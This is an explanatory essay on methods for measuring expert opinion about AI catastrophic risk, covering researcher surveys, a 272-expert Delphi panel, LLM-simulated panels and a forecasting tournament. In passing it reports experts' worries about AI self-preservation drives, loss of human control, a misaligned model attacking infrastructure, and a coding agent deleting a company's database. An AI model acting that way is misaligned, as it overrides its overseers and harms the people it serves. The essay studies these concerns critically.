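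These surveys usually treat anyone who has recently published AI research as an expert. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known one in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for about 20,000 people. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

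This definition leaves out some people who study AI for a living. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of venues omitted the two main conferences on AI ethics. A scholar of welfare algorithms would have received an invitation only if she had also published somewhere more technical. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition for its survey in summer 2024. It drew on people with papers in four AI categories of a public preprint archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

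Publishing AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every job. Although the two events sound almost the same, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs. Estimates that change by 69 years with the wording should be treated as rough, and there is no obvious reason why estimates of extinction risk would be more reliable.

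### Four questions about the worst outcomes

AI Impacts asked about extreme outcomes in two ways. It asked all participants to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each participant received one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the exact averages.

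| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

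The second and third rows are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, by more than chance would easily explain, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. If AI Impacts had specified one every time, the estimates might have been higher.

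Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected partly because some of them required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. But the question that made this assumption had the lowest mean in the table. Participants had to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, which may have lowered that mean, and the other three questions also covered severe disempowerment. Dietterich also doubts that most participants were doing a careful risk analysis. This broader complaint is harder to answer because the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions.

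Many news reports summarized the results as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This treats the median answer as a shared opinion and omits disempowerment, which the question also covered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some participants wrote in other outcomes.

The survey did ask about present harms, though critics also accuse it of drawing attention away from them. Participants rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% did so for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses.

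These answers are now three years old, and opinions about timing were already changing quickly when they were collected. The forecast date for even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median answers about extinction didn't change. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published them since.

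The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Because that threshold is far below extinction, the result doesn't show whether researchers now think extinction is more likely than they did in 2023.

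### Why the mean was three times the median

For the most widely asked extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can produce a gap like this. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, and the 80% answer alone would account for nearly half of that mean. Because probabilities can't go below zero, a very high answer can raise the mean much more than an answer of zero can lower it.

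A newspaper that prints only the median leaves out that four of the ten researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The median would also stay at 5% if the researcher who answered 80% had said 11%, or if the two who answered zero had said 4%. If the newspaper prints only the mean, readers may think a typical researcher puts the chance at about one in six, when seven of the ten put it at 10% or less.

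The median of researchers' estimates doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are, while a few high answers raise the mean and obscure the sceptics' low ones. Printing both, along with the share who gave at least 10% and the share who gave less than 1%, would take one more line. The best estimate of the risk itself depends on how one should pool experts' estimates, and may not be any of these figures.

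### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached didn't take part. On the question about long-run impact, 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers who put the chance below 5% were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 41%, and the median would fall below 5%. If instead those who put it at 5% or higher were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 73%.

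AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they took the survey. It described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, about 49% of the combined group would still have put it at 5% or more.

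Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. These differences probably had little effect on the headline figure, since academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, and highly cited researchers answered the long-run question much like everyone else. Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond but gave a higher median of 10%, so their lower response rate would have slightly lowered the survey's risk estimates.

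The best evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result comes from participants who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and few of them are likely to have taken the survey to spread alarm. But this evidence is much less informative about sceptics who refused to take part, such as Dietterich, because they aren't in any subgroup. Mitchell also didn't respond to her invitation, but her reason was that she generally ignores strangers who email to ask her for more work.

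In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining to take its survey. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it, and two of those said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts also thinks safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, though only 10% of participants said the social impact of advanced AI particularly interested them. The survey probably overstates concern a little. If most of the field dismissed the risk, response rates would have to differ greatly for nearly half of participants to put it at 10% or more.

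A survey is much less reliable when its participants know the topic beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience members weren't AI researchers, and AI had advanced since the AI Impacts survey, but much of the difference between the two results presumably comes from who chooses to attend an event about existential risk.

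### Asking researchers what worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts asking researchers for probabilities because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

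O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Researchers named malicious use most often, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. One wrote that they worried about how people deploy "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent AI going rogue. O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

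The 3% is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of mass unemployment could easily write "jobs". Respondents could name only one worry, and, as with the open question in the British poll on causes of extinction, they gave only what came to mind first. The category is also narrow. Another 4% of answers were about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values, and a fear of an engineered virus would probably have been counted under "malicious use".

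The response rate is a bigger problem for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey than for AI Impacts. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. The 7.6% they report counts everyone who started the survey. They work at a centre for responsible innovation, so researchers who care about the social effects of AI may have been more likely to answer, although nobody has tested this.

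### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for this disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts had used. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and people from the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that funded the study. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements taken from common objections to worrying about AI.

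The ratings formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but they seem to overlap more than that suggests. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

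Field also asked how well respondents knew some terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. For "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%.

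People who knew these terms tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% (only about four people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Even this weak correlation may come largely from how participants were recruited. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27 for academics, and they knew the safety terms much better. A small group that differs so much from everyone else on both measures could produce much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would show whether it holds among other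 researchers.

If the link is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, teaching people about the research should make them more worried, and the survey tested something close to this. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, including a summary of the problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts didn't clearly differ in their effects. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and few experts would change their minds after five minutes of reading.

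The other explanation is that people who are already worried learn the terms. This seems at least as plausible, since most of the terms come from writers who think the danger is serious, and a researcher who finds the subject silly has little reason to read them. The AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern, with a median answer of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because they are concerned.

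People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's participants didn't know "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of the sceptics had clearly thought about the question. One wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a disagreement about priorities that learning safety terms wouldn't resolve. The safety researchers knew less than others about some standard machine-learning methods, and blaming their fears on that would be as unfair as blaming scepticism on unfamiliarity with safety terms.

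A better test would offer an AI safety course to more researchers than it has room for, choose participants by lottery, and survey both groups a year later. If only the participants became more worried, Field's explanation would look much stronger, as long as the course also taught the best objections.

### Surveys with no place for the subject

Surveys of other professionals tend to focus on how generative AI affects their own work. For example, *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) reports what writers think of AI's limitations, which features they want, who they consider the author of AI-assisted work and whether they would disclose using it. 18% of the writers called AI a significant threat, but the question was about job security, so the answers can't show how many worry about catastrophe. Some writers added their own comments, for example about AI in education, and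 could have raised catastrophic risk there.

It was reasonable for the researchers to leave out catastrophe, because they wanted to know what writers need from AI tools. Writers know a lot about that, but no more than other people about pandemics or runaway software. A question on extinction would have produced a small opinion poll with an unrepresentative sample. The omission is a problem only if somebody cites the results as evidence of what professionals think about AI risk in general.

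When respondents have relevant knowledge that few others have, a survey should include at least one question about the worst thing that AI could plausibly do in their field, with space to explain how it would happen and an option to say that the idea is far-fetched. If a health ministry asked hospital microbiologists only about generative AI in diagnosis and paperwork, it would learn nothing from them about engineered viruses, even though few people would be better to ask. A similarly narrow survey of power-grid engineers could miss what they know about cyberattacks.

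## Delphi panels

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave their estimates once, without explaining them or seeing anyone else's. Experts on a Delphi panel can reconsider their answers over several anonymous rounds. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland used this method to ask 272 experts how much harm AI might do by 2030. The experts' answers look alarming, but their meaning depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined.

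### How the rounds work

In the usual procedure, as described in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a small team writes a questionnaire and sends it to a larger group of experts. The team summarises the answers and writes a new questionnaire based on them, and the experts get at least one chance to change their answers after seeing the group's. Gordon's *The Delphi Method* (2016) treats anonymity and feedback as the two essential elements of a Delphi. Anonymity allows a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, and the famous one to change position without embarrassment.

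Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will help someone kill a million people within five years. Nine say between 1% and 5%, and one says 40%. Her answer would be an outlier in an ordinary survey, but in a Delphi she can explain that a laboratory step the others consider difficult has recently become easy. The others may then raise their estimates or explain why they think she is wrong.

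This works only if the organisers ask for reasons. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) describes a standard procedure in which the rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable, and people with extreme estimates justify them in writing. But in many studies, especially laboratory ones, panellists give only a single number. An outlier then learns only that the others disagree with her, and the easiest response is to move her estimate towards theirs.

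Experts do tend to move. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, examined a two-round panel on ransomware and found that the spread of the human experts' answers, on their measure, fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The figures don't show whether the experts had learned something or had just grown tired of disagreeing. (In a related procedure, the IDEA protocol, experts also discuss their reasons with one another before they revise.)

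Repeated rounds can't fix a badly worded question. RAND, the American research institute where the method began, later published a critical evaluation that found conventional Delphi fell short of professional standards for questionnaires and experiments.

### Panels built to disagree

Most Delphi panels aim for consensus, but a policy Delphi is meant to bring out opposing positions. Turoff introduced the idea in a 1970 article, "The Design of a Policy Delphi", and wrote a chapter on it for the 1975 book he edited with Linstone. Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, describe a policy Delphi's aim as producing the strongest possible opposing viewpoints on an issue for policymakers to consider.

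A government might want advice on whether companies should need a licence to train the most advanced models. A consensus panel would probably report that most experts favour some kind of oversight. For a policy Delphi, organisers would recruit people who expect a catastrophe, people who think talk of catastrophe mostly helps AI companies, and people who would rather spend money on checking welfare algorithms. Each would answer the others' best arguments, and the report would set out the competing positions.

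A policy Delphi report preserves minority views that averaging would hide. It could also make a fringe view look as widely held as a mainstream one, so it should state how many panellists hold each position. A policy Delphi is a poor way to estimate a probability. When a question has a factual answer, it makes more sense to let experts pool what they know and see whether they converge.

The 272-expert study included both kinds of question. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks is largely factual, while disagreement about who is responsible for addressing them is largely about values. But they used the same consensus rule for both. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority had to choose the median itself. (The required majority is 60% in the main text and 50% in the supplement.)

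One panellist rated regulators "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes people commit. Most panellists rated regulators much higher. This panellist was objecting to what the question meant by "responsible", but the ratings recorded the objection only as a low score. A policy Delphi would have put the objection to the other panellists for a response.

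### What the 272 experts estimated

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The questionnaire covered the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, and experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

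The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. After the first round, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other panellists' comments, and could revise their own answers.

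Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
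| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether from misuse, misaligned goals or accident. With mitigations, environmental harm also stayed above 10%, as did inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

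The fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert, for example, may have pictured voluntary testing and another compulsory licences.

The count of 18 risks is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across that threshold. They describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, states the result more strongly. Its headline finding is that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and it adds that most risk-governance frameworks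 would classify such a probability as "intolerable".

The paper's sources for that last claim are guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams. A 10% chance that a dam will fail and drown a town is plainly intolerable, but the definition of catastrophe also covers a $100 billion loss across the world economy, and it is much less obvious that a 10% chance of that is intolerable.

### When lost wages count as a catastrophe

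The top level of the study's severity scale starts at a million deaths for physical harm, extending up to an existential threat to humanity, and at $100 billion for financial loss. Meeting either threshold was enough for the top rating, and the comments that Saeri and colleagues published show that some experts chose it because of financial loss alone.

One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, this would count as catastrophic, even in a future where AI was benefiting society overall. Another wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. A similar comment concerned the damage cyberattacks already do. These panellists gave catastrophe a high probability because they expected an existing problem to continue.

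The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore hard to interpret, because it could combine one expert's fear of an engineered pandemic with another's estimate of the global cost of ransomware. Helen, the hospital microbiologist, worries about viruses, which are in the same risk category as malware. A million deaths and the financial cost of malware are also at the same severity level. A minister can't tell from the 21% how much of it reflects concern about deaths.

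During pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no level to choose. One panellist asked what to do in that case.

The definition must also explain some of the gap between this panel and forecasting tournaments, where the threshold was 800 million deaths and estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A separate question about deaths would have lengthened an already long survey, but asking it for only the five or six deadliest risks would have made the results far more useful.

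### Who was on the panel

The organisers recruited experts from their own database, participant referrals, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and the referrals, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. If all 163 are among the panel's 272 members, about 40% of the panel came through self-nomination or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation through those routes and ignored it.

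Panellists needed two years' experience in a relevant role, such as a post in AI governance or risk, or at least three substantial publications on the subject. This favours people who think AI risk is worth making a career of. The study's many co-authors, most of whom were panellists, include someone from Good Ancestors, the group that had helped Australians draft submissions about catastrophic risk. But they also include staff from IBM Research and a large bank, and universities employed 45% of the panellists who gave an employer. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer may be more worried than experts in general.

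Letting experts rate only their own fields could also raise the estimates, since people often choose to study a danger because it worries them. The number of experts who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Panellists claimed expertise broadly, in more than eight of the 24 risks on average.

All 272 experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their expertise, which provides a partial check on this. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation. Both had also scored high on severity, so specialists' worries about their own subjects can't fully explain those rankings. But nobody asked the non-specialists for probabilities, so we can't use this check to tell whether 21% is too high. The panel's concerns were also scattered, since nearly three-quarters left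 out even the most common choice.

Of the 211 panellists whose region is listed, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. A more representative panel might have ranked the risks differently, but it wouldn't necessarily have been less concerned. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction than the other respondents.

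Together, these choices probably raise the probabilities, but nobody can estimate by how much from the study alone. The ranking of risks seems more trustworthy than the percentages, because a general tendency to worry would raise every percentage.

### Why the 18 figures can't be added up

If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. That would leave about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding the probabilities would not give the overall chance, because 18 risks of at least 10% each total at least 180%.

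This is wrong too, because the risks aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Some other categories are causes of disasters rather than disasters themselves. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment and AI races. If a company rushed out a model under competitive pressure, no regulator stopped it, and someone used it to start a pandemic, the pandemic could count as a catastrophe under four headings.

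Someone who held all these beliefs could put the chance of at least one catastrophe as low as 21.5%, if they thought the others would happen only alongside one from dangerous capabilities. They could also put it close to 100%, if they thought the risks overlapped very little. The study can't narrow this range because different experts rated different risks, and the researchers didn't ask all 272 experts for the combined probability, which would have given a direct answer. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that readers shouldn't infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

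### Disagreement over the worst outcomes

The experts' typical answers on severity clustered around "substantial" harm, which means 1 to 99 casualties on the physical scale. They disagreed most about how many of their 100 points to assign to catastrophe.

The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, gives a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise answered, their individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, the most likely explanation is that many experts gave low figures and a smaller group gave very high ones. For example, 96 experts at 8% and 24 at 75% would produce almost the same average and spread, with no answer near the average. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so anyone can check the actual distribution.

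The rounds unsurprisingly failed to settle this, since reading one another's comments can clear up misunderstandings but can't supply missing evidence. Experts on cybercrime can start from last year's losses, but there is no record of past disasters caused by misaligned AI from which to work out a rate. The experts also pictured different futures. One expected that by 2030 models could reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought that a misaligned model with such abilities could attack critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller accidents, and explained that this made their distribution less polarised. Some doubted that AI systems could have goals of their own.

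The feedback did at least let the rest of the panel read the sceptical view and respond to it, which a one-off survey can't do. An AI-generated summary, shown above the individual comments, included some experts' view that AI lacked true goals. One panellist quoted the summary and replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a task is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters.

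The paper's main results for the severity ratings are averages, which don't show how divided the experts were. The supplement contains three to five comments on each risk, but they were chosen partly because they reflected a pattern across multiple experts, so even a good reason that only one expert thought of was less likely to be included.

### A risk with no place on the scale

One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems can suffer or have other interests that people ought to respect. The severity scale had ten columns for different kinds of harm, including deaths, property damage, environmental damage and loss of privacy, but none for harm to AI systems.

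The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found this difficult. An expert who wanted to record a million suffering AI systems would have had to decide how many human rights violations that was equivalent to. The questions about vulnerability had the same problem, because the list of those who might be harmed contained developers, users and members of the public but no AI systems.

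The comments show that a single low score could conceal concerns that call for very different policy responses. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another thought current systems probably had no welfare to protect, and worried instead that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed otherwise. This panellist considered catastrophic mistakes of that kind reasonably likely in the 2030s, after the study's five-year period. A third put the neglect of AI welfare among their three greatest concerns.

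Saeri and colleagues handled the result fairly well. They left AI welfare out of the main figures, put the data in the supplement, and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. But they still include AI welfare when they report that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the ratings are too unclear to plot, they can't support that claim either, and "all 23 other risks" would have been more accurate.

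Saeri and colleagues included AI welfare in their study, so they needed a scale that could record what the experts thought about it. A separate question would have been enough, with an option to say that AI systems can't be harmed. They could also reasonably have left the subject out, since most people would find it strange to weigh the suffering of software against a million human deaths, and a scale that covered every possible victim would be unusable.

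### Can language models replace the panel?

Delphi studies are slow and experts are expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the panellists with language models. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) tried to forecast the future of generative AI using one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as both the organiser and the experts. The researchers wrote the opening questions. As the organiser, the model wrote later questions and summarised the answers. As the experts, it answered the questions under randomly assigned nationalities, educational backgrounds and specialisms. The researchers ran the five-round process 12 times, varying the numbers of experts and questions.

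Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, and economic inequality between countries in 11. The simulated experts proposed "AI embassies" and a global fund for AI development. They mentioned risks only in passing and often treated a lack of AI as the problem. Existential risk and the possibility of conscious AI didn't come up in any run.

The model's training data almost certainly contained the idea of extinction, since it ran to October 2023, by which time newspapers had widely covered such warnings. The researchers suggest that the omission might come from the model, its training data or the design of the study, and they acknowledge that they framed their questions constructively. The design also made the omission more likely because, after each round, the organiser based new questions on the average answers rather than the most controversial ones, so a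 view held by only one simulated expert had little chance of reaching the next round.

A panel of 15 simulated experts is closer to one well-read person answering in 15 roles than to 15 independent experts. Running the process 12 times doesn't make the omission more informative, because the same model with the same opening questions will tend to leave out the same things.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more rigorously, using newer models and comparing their answers with actual results or human estimates. In one test, panels of five simulated experts predicted how well various AI agents had done on cybersecurity tasks. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. In another test, two panels of human experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI assistance could develop working malware. The human panels differed from each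 other by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5 points.

The simulated panels did worse when they had less evidence to draw on. When asked how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, both gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating catastrophic risk from AI looks much more like these sea-level questions than like predicting a benchmark score.

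The simulated experts disagreed little, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in minority views. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 after seeing the group's feedback. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than whether the persona was a malware engineer or a compliance officer. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that disagreement between models is a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

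Newer models may give better estimates, but a panel also needs members who know different things. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Google's Gemini matched the direction of sleep specialists' ratings on 95% of the items in an insomnia questionnaire but didn't reproduce the practical reasoning they drew from experience. A microbiologist may have noticed that a difficult laboratory step has become easy but not published this, so a model couldn't learn it from her papers.

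Simulated panels seem more useful for testing a questionnaire before the experts see it. When the models in the ransomware study gave oddly low figures for ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. It was about the amount paid by victims who did pay, but most of the simulated experts had started from the average loss across all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. With clearer wording, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. A trial run like this costs little, and it might have revealed before September 2025 that some panellists would count a million lost salaries as a catastrophe.

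## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between experts

The experts on the 2025 Delphi panel could mean different things by a catastrophe, and they had no financial reward for accuracy. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems by writing questions precise enough that an outsider could later determine the answers, and by giving prizes for accuracy. Participants work in teams and write down their reasons so that others can challenge them. They also spend far longer on the subject than people answering a survey.

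### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, meaning generalists with an exceptional record in past forecasting tournaments, and the rest were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined teams debated again and could revise their forecasts. In a fourth stage, the teams looked at one another's work. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and participants could win prizes for good explanations as well as for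 accuracy.

On AI, the tournament asked for the chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would reduce the world's population to below 5,000, which counted as extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
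| More than 10% of humanity dies | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. That makes sense if they expected a nuclear war to leave survivors. Although the superforecasters' figures for AI were low, both groups gave it the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters.

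The teams' arguments about extinction were mostly about whether a capable AI system could cause it. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them would take a lot of resources, and that humans would fight back. Others listed engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and added that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

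Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite rewards for sharing persuasive arguments. They find this puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a forecast is too far off for them to be embarrassed by getting it wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation. A simpler explanation that also fits is that they expected the danger to come later.

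The experts also had closer ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. According to the tournament's own figures, 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The "domain experts" were thus drawn partly from a community that was already worried about AI. A different way of recruiting AI specialists might have produced a lower median, though this doesn't mean the experts were wrong.

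### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

Organisers can reward forecasts about 2024 or 2030 once the outcomes are known, but this doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, which is too far away, or about extinction, which would leave no one to reward. For these questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had proposed for top forecasters. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the two groups' actual answers scored best.

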